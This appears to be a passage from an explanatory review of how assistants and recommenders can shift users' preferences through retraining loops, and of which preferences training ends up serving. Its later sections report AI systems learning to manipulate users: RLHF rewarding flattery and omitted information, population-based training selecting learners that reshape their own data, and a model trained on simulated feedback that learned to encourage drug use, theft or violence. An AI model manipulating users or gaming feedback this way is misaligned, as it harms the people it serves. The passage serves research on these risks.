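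Another option is to rescale the whole reward function to a fixed size after every round. With equal influence, this leads to the correct ranking for any positive b, but more slowly when b is larger.

### From ratings to comparisons

The results so far are for numerical ratings and squared error, while RLHF usually fits the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons. The same equation holds for comparisons if the model's influence adds to the log-odds of a choice:

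ln(p / (1 − p)) = s + b h_t

Here p is the share of people who choose the detailed answer over the brief one, s is the reward difference that reflects their independent taste, and h_t is the difference the deployed model has learned. Retraining gives h_(t+1) = s + b h_t. If 80% of people would independently choose detail, s is 1.39. With b = 0.5, the learned difference settles at 2.77, and 94% of people choose detail.

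Suppose instead that half the labellers follow their own taste, while the other half choose detail exactly as often as the deployed model predicts. If the first model predicts 80%, the share choosing detail in the next batch is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 80% = 80%, so nothing changes. Hardt finds the same pattern in language models trained on a mixture of human and model-written text. With a steady supply of human text, the model converges to the human distribution. If half the influence comes from the assistant, the final share could therefore be 94% or 80%, depending on whether that influence strengthens people's tastes or replaces them.

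The log-odds condition is also doubtful because people react to the answers they receive, and a policy can turn a small change in reward into a large change in answers. Suppose that 80% of people choose detail if their assistant never writes at length, and that this share falls steadily to 30% if it always does. Let β be 0.1, and let the reference model give both answers equally often. A developer who trains only on the newest labels will get this sequence:

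1. At first, 80% choose detail, so the next assistant almost always writes at length.
2. People tire of long answers and only 30% choose detail, so the next assistant is almost always brief.
3. With brief answers everywhere, 80% choose detail again, and the cycle repeats.

A stable point does exist, where the assistant writes at length 58% of the time and 51% of people choose detail. But the policy is so sensitive to the reward that retraining overshoots this point every time. Other cases have no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least one half and always 1 otherwise, so no prediction can be right.

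Keeping old labels can stop the cycle. If the developer trained on all the labels so far, with equal numbers from each round, the swings would die out after about five retrainings. If it discounted old labels so heavily that the newest round carried more than about a third of the weight, the swings would continue. Discounting makes sense when preferences drift for outside reasons, but it can make this kind of feedback worse.

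Choosing at random among successive models is a more general solution. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that many common learning methods produce a sequence of models whose random mixture is stable, however the models change the data. A mixture is stable if no single model would have fitted the resulting data better than the mixture did. This approach works even when a single stable model doesn't exist or would take too long to compute, but it doesn't bring the learned reward any closer to people's independent tastes.

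### Simulations of value lock-in

In Hardt's equation, people's independent tastes stay fixed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, ask what happens when people need to adapt to a changing society. Each simulated person has values V, a list of numbers. Their personal assistant has an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would best suit current circumstances. At each step,

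M_(t+1) = M_t + λ (V_t − M_t)

V_(t+1) = V_t + α (M_t − V_t) + w (E_t − V_t) + social influence + random exploration

The assistant updates its estimate, M, at rate λ, the person learns from their circumstances at rate w, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards M. Because M is an average of the person's past values, this pull is always towards the past. The researchers assumed the pull when they wrote the equation, so the simulation isn't evidence that real assistants have this effect.

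The useful result is how much delay the pull would cause. Leave out social influence and chance, and suppose that E moves by v at each step. Once the person is moving at the same speed, the assistant's estimate trails them by v/λ, so it pulls them back by αv/λ per step. Learning has to make up for this as well as keep pace with E:

w × gap = v + αv/λ

The person's values therefore trail their circumstances by (1/w)(1 + α/λ) steps of change. With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone whose assistant has no influence. An assistant that updated its estimate five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24 steps.

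In simulations of 1,000 people with assistants, stronger pulls also slowed recovery from sudden changes in E, and faster updating removed much of the delay. Tomašev and colleagues call the delay value lock-in, but in their equations it is temporary if circumstances stop changing, because the assistant's estimate catches up with the person and the pull disappears. Moving towards E is also an improvement by definition in the model, though they acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary.

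*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a permanent kind of lock-in, in which a group becomes certain of something false. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person learns from noisy observations and from the AI, which learns from everyone's opinions. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own views. They therefore count those views twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from their overconfident opinions, and the error grows.

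Let p be the weight the AI gives each person's opinion and q the weight each person gives the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The group fails to find the truth if

(N − 1) p q > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But this assumes that the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of people grows. If the AI gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, lock-in would occur only if q were above 1, meaning that people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow.

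The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents started with opinions on contested topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents updated their views. On all four topics, the agents ended up close together near one end of the scale. The set-up made some convergence likely, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The researchers did not tell the agents to become extreme, so the shift toward one end of the scale is a finding, but it may reflect how this language model behaves more than how people do.

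### Evidence for each step

A real assistant enters this loop only if it changes users' preferences, the change lasts until they give feedback, and the developer trains on that feedback. A weakness at any step reduces b. Suppose b would be 0.5 if every rater used the assistant and gave ratings straight away. If only half of them use it and half the effect fades before they rate, b is 0.125. With a = 1, the learned reward then settles at 1.14 times the independent taste instead of 2 times.

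There is good evidence that AI can shift opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Most participants didn't notice the bias, even when the assistant disagreed with them.

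That study used a strongly biased assistant and measured opinions in the same session. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

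The covert version had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. But lack of exposure can't fully explain its weaker effect, because the estimated effect on people who received at least one argument was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the subject also received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

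For an assistant trained on preferences, the more relevant question is whether it changes which answers people like. An assistant rarely has a reason to mention basic income, but every answer it writes has a length, a tone and a format, so people are almost certain to be exposed to its style. They may not come to prefer that style, and neither experiment measured whether they do. Both experiments also used an assistant instructed to push people towards a chosen view, whereas preference training tends to give people more of what they already choose.

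Older psychological research gives some reason to expect an effect on tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Labellers' preferences are weak or uncertain in many choices between two similar answers. But these studies also suggest that choosing could change a labeller's taste even if nobody had deployed the assistant.

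Some changes of opinion last long enough to reach the next round of training. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that shift remained three weeks later. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. By comparison, data for Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 were collected in roughly weekly rounds. It is unknown whether a preference for long answers would last as long as these changes of opinion.

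It is harder to establish whether the people an assistant influences also supply its training data. Paid annotators judge answers from successive models. Members of the public use assistants for much longer, but developers don't always train directly on their reactions. Meta's AI characters, for example, were not trained directly on them.

Users may also leave before their influenced preferences reach the data. In the eight-week experiment, participants given the covertly persuasive chatbot used it about as much as others used theirs, but rated it as more biased and were less willing to continue using it. If people who dislike an assistant's influence stop using it, its users will seem to like it more on average, even though nobody's taste has changed.

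The last step, training on feedback from people who have worked with earlier models, is standard in RLHF. But training could also weaken some kinds of influence. Velez and colleagues found that a reward model scored openly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations below covertly persuasive ones. An assistant trained on such scores might learn to avoid open persuasion.

### Looking for the whole loop

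No study has observed a deployed assistant change people's preferences, a later model learn the changed preferences, and that model then change them further. Qiu and colleagues came closest by analysing about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations with 167,000 users over a year, from a collection called WildChat. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion, and checked whether it began to fall faster when the chat site switched to a new version of the underlying model.

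On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. Other measures gave less consistent results. Over the whole period, variety fell among conversations with GPT-4 but rose among those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

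These results are consistent with a feedback loop, but they have other possible explanations. People may use a new version for a narrower range of things because it is better at some tasks. The researchers couldn't rule out other changes that happened on the same dates, and OpenAI may not have trained on these users' conversations. The analysis also measured what people wrote about, not which answers they preferred, so the change could be covariate shift.

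Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter the answers people see. Either could show whether an assistant changes its users' preferences. To test the rest of the loop, a company would also have to train a separate model on each group's choices, give that model to the same group, and measure whether the groups' preferences moved further apart.

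## Can the original preferences be recovered from influenced data?

Once a retraining loop has settled, a developer can't tell from choices alone what people would have wanted without the assistant. Many combinations of original preferences and influence fit the same data equally well. The original preferences are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't single out one answer. Reward learning has a milder version of this problem even when nobody's preferences change.

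### What choices leave open when preferences are fixed

Because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, comparisons leave one constant undetermined for each prompt. This rarely matters for training, because the policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt. But a developer cannot use the rewards to compare how satisfied people are with answers about sleep and with answers about tax.

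Comparisons are more informative within a prompt. If people always chose the better answer, their choices would give only a ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses the fact that noisy choices also show how much better one answer is than another.

IRL leaves more open, because reward can move between steps without changing behaviour. Suppose someone can take a job now, or study for a year and then take a different job. They count next year's rewards at 90% of this year's. Two reward functions could explain their choices:

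| | Values the later job | Values studying |
|---|---|---|
| Job now | 8 | 8 |
| Year of study | 0 | 9 |
| Later job | 10 | 0 |

Choosing to study is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to someone who values the later job, and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 to someone who values studying. Both people would make the same choices, and the same mistakes equally often if they were noisily rational. The general form of this change is potential shaping:

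R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, γ is the discount rate, and Φ can be any function of the state. In the example, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for being a student and 0 otherwise.

This ambiguity is harmless in most uses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that it causes no problems when the learned reward is used in the environment it came from, but that the reward may fail elsewhere. Suppose the person in the example became less patient and counted next year's rewards at 50%. They would take the job now if they value the later job (8 against 5), but would still study if they value studying (9 against 8).

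### How wrong can the model of choice be?

IRL also depends on a behavioural model, a rule for how rewards produce behaviour. Call the assumed rule f and the rule people actually follow g. If the true reward is R*, the method sees the behaviour g(R*) and returns a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, say that f tolerates g, up to an error ε, under these conditions:

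- R_h is always within ε of R*.
- R_h would also be within ε of R* if people really did follow f.
- People never behave in a way that f treats as impossible.

They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated rewards.

For noisy rationality, they prove that f tolerates g only if people behave exactly as f predicts for someone whose reward is within ε of their own. This generalises a result in Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, which treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. A wrong assumption about how often people make mistakes meets the condition, because someone who makes more mistakes behaves like someone whose rewards are all smaller by the same factor.

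A wrong discount rate doesn't meet it, even if the error is tiny. Suppose the true rate is 0.9 and the method assumes 0.89. A second person gets −891 from studying and 1,000 from the later job. At the true rate, studying is worth 9 both to this person and to the one who values the later job, so they behave identically and the method has to return the same reward for both. At a rate of 0.89, studying is worth 8.9 to the person who values the later job and −1 to the second person, so their rewards favor different choices between studying and taking the job now. The reward the method returns will therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

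Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for any error in the discount rate if actions affect what happens next. The distance between the true and learned rewards can then reach about 0.5. They prove a similar result for errors about where each action leads. If people's behaviour can depart from the model in any small way, the distance can come close to 1, even if all the candidate rewards are the same size.

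These are worst-case results, so a single problematic pair of rewards is enough to establish them. Ruling out rewards as extreme as −891 and 1,000 would remove the example above, but a developer would need some reason to believe that real preferences aren't that extreme.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that cause large errors, but only by changing people's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

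average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × (average KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour)

where c measures how sharply the likelihood curves. Roughly, log-concavity requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. In their experiments, which included human play of a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model of behaviour didn't lead to large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and that a small difference in parameters can still reverse a ranking.

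### What this means for a likelihood with no date in it

None of these papers analyses preferences that change. But a developer who wants to know what people prefer now can treat the current reward as R* and ask whether a model with fixed preferences is robust to the mixture of old and new labels.

Suppose two periods each supply half the labels. If the share choosing the detailed answer falls from 80% to 60%, the pooled share is 70%. The estimated reward difference is then 0.85, about twice the current difference of 0.41, but the ranking is still correct. If the share falls from 53% to 49%, the pooled share is 51%. The estimated difference is then 0.04, while the current difference is −0.04. The error is only 0.08, as Hong and colleagues' result would suggest, but the ranking is reversed, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's measure.

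Reversing a near-tie does little harm, because people barely care which answer they get. A strong current preference reverses only after a large change, which is easier to detect. Mild drift is therefore less alarming for single comparisons than the worst-case theorems suggest. The theorems are more relevant to assistants that carry out long tasks, where large positive and negative rewards at different steps can offset each other.

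### Two explanations for the same settled data

Influence adds an ambiguity that remains even if the model of how people choose is exactly right. In the retraining equation, people's average rating of an answer is their independent taste plus b times the reward the deployed model assigns to it. The learned reward settles at taste / (1 − b), so different combinations of taste and b can produce the same learned reward.

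If people's taste is 2 and the model has no influence (b = 0), the reward settles at 2. If their taste is 1 and b is 0.5, it settles at 1 / (1 − 0.5), which is also 2. People give the answer an average rating of 2 in both cases, as they would if their taste were 0.2 and b were 0.9, or if their taste were 3 and b were −0.5. If the developer withdrew the assistant and its influence faded, ratings would stay at 2 where there had been no influence but fall to 1 where b had been 0.5.

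The ranking of answers can be just as uncertain. In the earlier example, the rewards settled at 1.25 for a frank answer and 2.0 for a flattering one, although people independently preferred the frank one. People who had always preferred flattery, and valued the two answers at 1.25 and 2.0, would produce the same data without any influence.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this is a general problem. If a single deployed model always makes the same prediction for the same input, the developer can't use data collected under it to separate the prediction's effect from the input's own effect, even with a record of every prediction. Separating them requires cases where the same input received different predictions.

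Strong assumptions can take the place of such cases. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover people's true ratings from one snapshot of ratings that a recommender has influenced. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, and make five. Among other things, they assume that the system recommends items similar to those a person has already rated, that people follow its recommendations at a constant rate α, and that its effects never dominate their own tastes. The method then shrinks each pattern in the ratings by a fixed formula:

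true strength = (−1 + √(1 + 4α × observed strength²)) / (2α × observed strength)

A pattern with an observed strength of 1 shrinks to 0.73 if α is 0.5, and to 0.62 if α is 1. The snapshot doesn't determine α, so the analyst has to choose it. The method may be more useful for comparing datasets. Its score for a recommender's overall influence was 0.15 for a music dataset with strong social influence and 0.11 for one with weak influence.

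### Recovering taste while the estimates are still moving

Each retrained model assigns a different reward to the same answer, so retraining produces cases where the input is the same but the prediction is different. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining can be enough to recover people's independent taste.

Suppose the deployed model starts with a reward of 0 for an answer, and the next two estimates are 1 and 1.5. The changes are 1 and 0.5. Under the retraining equation, each change is b times the one before, so

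b = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

taste = 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1

The developer can now calculate that the reward will settle at 2. If people's taste were 2 and the model had no influence, the estimates would have been 0, 2 and 2. The developer can therefore use the early rounds, but not the settled data, to tell whether the model influenced people or their taste was 2 all along.

The same calculation works for comparisons if influence adds to the log-odds of a choice. Estimates of 0, 1 and 1.5 then correspond to 50%, 73% and 82% of people choosing the answer. If influence differs between answers, the developer can calculate b separately for each one.

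Once the loop has settled, both changes are zero and their ratio is undefined. The method becomes unreliable well before that. After five rounds, the next two changes in the example are about 0.031 and 0.016. If the developer overestimates the last reward by 0.02, the calculated b rises from 0.5 to 1.14, which would imply that the reward never settles. The same error in the second round would have raised b only to 0.52.

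The method also assumes that taste and influence stay the same from round to round. If they vary, the change between estimates becomes

next change = b_new × last change + (b_new − b_old) × old reward + (taste_new − taste_old)

If the model has no influence but people's taste drifts from 1 to 1.5 between rounds, the estimates are again 0, 1 and 1.5. The method would give 0.5 for b and an unchanged taste of 1, wrongly attributing the drift to the model's influence.

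More rounds don't solve this, because the next estimate would be 1.75 whether b stays at 0.5 or the taste itself drifts to 1.75. A developer could rule out drift by assuming that tastes change slowly or rarely, as methods for changing rewards in IRL do. An assistant's influence may also build up over months, so that the ratings in each round depend on earlier models as well as the current one.

### What data would separate taste from influence?

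The two explanations for a settled rating of 2 predict different results for data collected in other ways:

| Data | Taste 2, no influence | Taste 1, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled ratings from users | 2 | 2 |
| Ratings from before the assistant's release | 2 | 1 |
| Ratings from people the assistant hasn't influenced | 2 | 1 |
| Ratings from users randomly given a model that assigns the answer a reward of 0 | 2 | 1 |

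To use any of these, the developer needs to know the date of each label, the model the person had been using, and the reward that model assigned to the answer. Companies can easily record most of this for their own products, though keeping long histories of individual users raises privacy concerns. Many people use several AI assistants, so no single company has a full record of what has influenced them.

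Records can also help correct exposure bias. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) does this using a recommender's logged probabilities of showing each item. In simulations, the method improved recommendations without showing people random items. Like inverse-propensity weighting, though, it doesn't undo changes in taste.

Randomly varying the model is the most practical way to measure influence. Suppose users rate an answer 1 on average when their model gives it a reward of 0, and 2 on average when their model gives it a reward of 2. Then b is (2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 0.5 and taste is 1. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find enough people for such an experiment. Deciding what to vary is harder, because some changes, such as more flattering medical advice, could harm people, while others, such as shorter answers,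 are only a minor inconvenience. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that companies may avoid randomisation because they are concerned about users' welfare or the value of their product.

The experiment also shows influence only within the range of rewards it covers. If the models' rewards vary between 1.8 and 2.2, estimating what people would think without any influence means extending a straight line far beyond the data. The experiment also has to last long enough for tastes to change, which could take months.

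Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found ways to identify influence without randomisation. For example, if people's independent taste rises in a straight line with an answer's length but the deployed model's reward follows a curve, any curve in people's ratings must come from the model. The only extra step is recording the model's rewards, but the method relies on knowing the shape of people's independent tastes, which nobody has observed separately from the model's influence.

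People who don't use assistants are easy to find, since there are still billions of them. But their tastes may differ from users' for other reasons, and they may still read text written with AI. Suppose non-users have an independent taste of 1 but absorb half as much influence as users. They would rate the answer 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and a developer who treated 1.5 as the original taste would miss half of the influence on users. As AI-written text spreads, people with no exposure will become harder to find, and those who remain will be less like typical users.

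Labels from before an assistant's release avoid this problem, and a developer can still collect them before releasing each new model. They would show what people wanted before they used that model, but not what they wanted before they used its predecessors or competitors. For preferences from before assistants were widespread, researchers have to rely on old datasets, such as the comparisons of summaries that OpenAI published in 2020. These came from small groups of paid labellers judging the weaker models of the time, and they don't cover many of the things people now ask assistants to do. Tastes may also have drifted since then for reasons unrelated to AI.

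## Which of a person's changing preferences does training serve?

A developer who knew exactly what people wanted before they used its assistant would still have to decide whether to serve those preferences or the ones people have now. In ordinary training, developers make this choice without stating it, and some versions of this training reward a system for changing people's preferences.

### A model in which the person can change

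The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, in which a system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues extends it to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- the states s that the outside world can be in
- the states of mind θ that the person can be in
- the actions a that the system can take
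- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) for how likely each action is to lead to each new state and state of mind
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each state of mind

A state of mind includes anything that affects a person's judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each reward function also evaluates actions that the person would experience in a different state of mind. For example, people can say while sober how an assistant should treat them when they are drunk.

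In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He rates the two actions very differently in each state of mind:

| Action | Original Bob's rating | Conspiracy theorist Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

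Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, each given at the time. Bob rates the first conspiracy theory −100 because his preferences have not yet changed when he sees it, but he rates every later one 100. Over H steps, the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing. Influencing Bob therefore gives a lower total than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20), but a higher one over three (100 against 30).

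Over ten steps, the better policy depends on which Bob is the judge:

| Policy | Bob at each step | Bob at the start | Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always do nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could have. In a second example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. The ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana, and no formula that uses only the ratings can do both.

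### What common training methods reward

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually maximise total engagement. Each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment, so these systems in effect serve preferences as they change. The first column of the table above shows this objective, under which turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the better strategy from the third step.

In RLHF, people usually compare answers after reading them in full, so if an answer changes a reader's mind, the reader judges it by their new views. This is closest to the last column, where influence is rewarded even over a single step. This setup rewards flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out inconvenient information if these make readers approve of the answer by the time they finish it.

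A developer can also fit a reward model once, freeze it, and train an assistant to score well on it over long simulated conversations. The assistant then serves the preferences people had when the developer collected the data. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a user, Charlie, who still endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those habits, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected the data, the highest-scoring policy would keep him one, and would draw him back if he lost interest.

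Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises reward by his initial standards would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would rate every day of it at −10.

To match a training method to one set of preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume, among other things, that the system can work out the person's state of mind and that everyone's state of mind changes in the same way. The match also depends on whether a step is a single token or a whole reply. If it is a whole reply, RLHF looks like a method that serves current preferences and ignores the future. The categories describe what ideal training would reward, which may differ from what real training produces.

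Periodic retraining doesn't necessarily free someone from lock-in. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories in the next round of data collection, and the new reward model will match the old one. Retraining helps if people's preferences change despite the assistant's influence, as Charlie's might after he talks to a friend.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

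If influencing the person increases reward only over three or more steps, an obvious remedy is to make the system plan less far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this for a simple class of cases, in which there are finitely many states, every action has a predictable result, and the person has two possible reward functions and cannot return from the second to the first. Suppose the changed person would, in the long run, give a higher average rating per step than the unchanged person would under any policy. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time ratings will change the person.

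This is because changing someone reduces reward once, while the resulting gain recurs. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then gains 1 per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies.

Short horizons cause a different problem. Suppose a good article gets a rating of 2, while clickbait gets 3 but leaves the reader disillusioned, so that every later article gets only 1. A system that maximizes only the next rating will choose clickbait. Over three steps, clickbait followed by two articles gets a total of 5, while three articles get 6, so a system that maximizes the three-step total will avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a horizon long enough to account for the harm from clickbait may also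 be long enough for a system to learn to make people addicted.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might always pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction depends on what it will show afterwards. Each time the developer deploys it and retrains it on the results, it learns to choose videos that lead to more watch time from its later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. An assistant trained on whether users come back the following week could learn to plan far ahead in the same way.

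### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could choose deliberately.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Can reward turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
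| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve beyond their natural course, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | Often leaves the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can achieve |
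| Privileged reward | One state of mind chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is one of the paper's own proposals. A policy qualifies if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. The system then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved under one of these reward functions without making it worse under another.

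This rule still allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Cook Taylor and teacher Taylor would each prefer their own career, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule allows only doing nothing. A single state of mind, even one the person is very unlikely to reach, can rule out a policy, so the rule gets stricter as the range of possible changes grows.

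Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective they examine either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use, so developers will have to judge which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Objections

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result in Bob's case. He scores 800 as a conspiracy theorist and 100 otherwise, so if the ratings measure how good each moment is for him, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes ratings from different states of mind are on the same scale.

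Preference data give little reason to believe that ratings from different states of mind are comparable. Adding 200 to each of the original Bob's ratings would leave his choices unchanged, since choices depend only on differences between ratings. But over ten steps, doing nothing would now score 2,100 under the real-time objective, and showing him conspiracy theories would score 1,000. Which option scores higher under that objective therefore depends on a constant that comparisons can't reveal. Final reward has the same problem. Initial reward and ParetoUD avoid it because they never compare ratings across states of mind.

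Maximizing real-time reward can even mean influencing someone who prefers inaction both before and after the influence. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. Maximizing real-time reward still means choosing influence, because each step after the first then earns 20 instead of 5.

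Adding the person's state of mind to the state, the standard defence of a fixed reward, leaves the same choice open.

The most serious practical objection concerns the "do nothing" baseline. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had taken no action, and three of the eight objectives depend on this comparison. They acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. A recommender has to show something. In their clickbait example, they count ordinary news as inaction because a site ranking by upvotes would show it by default, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For an assistant, inaction could mean refusing to answer, giving the previous model's answer or leaving the person to use a competitor. An assistant that makes people want longer answers than they would on their own might look neutral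 compared with a competitor that does the same.

The baseline can also be bad. Someone developing a gambling addiction would "naturally" come to want gambling more, and an objective that preserves this course would count recovery as a distortion if the assistant caused it.

The examples are also tiny, with known reward functions and one or two possible actions in most of them. They prove that each objective can fail, but they can't show how often it would. They describe the best possible policy, which a real system might never find.

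### Do systems learn to change their data?

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms find such strategies. They distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether an algorithm can respond to it. A recommender might predict clicks more accurately if it drove away unpredictable users, but an algorithm that learns only from the error on each prediction would have no way to discover this.

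In one test, an algorithm predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. The bad prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating helps its future self, but the researchers told it to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

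Ordinary learning algorithms generally behaved as intended. The researchers also tried adding population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own future easier scored better and got copied, so the population often learned the unintended strategy, even though the performance measure was the same. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed in some cases.

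Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender in which some drift in users' interests was inevitable. Population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

The simulations suggest a risk for assistants too. A developer might train several versions, release each to some users for a month and keep the one with the happiest users, which is a similar selection process. A version that made its users easier to please could be the one kept, even if its own training never rewarded that.

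### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on ratings from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

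The experiment covered 28 types of situation and about 128,000 opening prompts, in four groups:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
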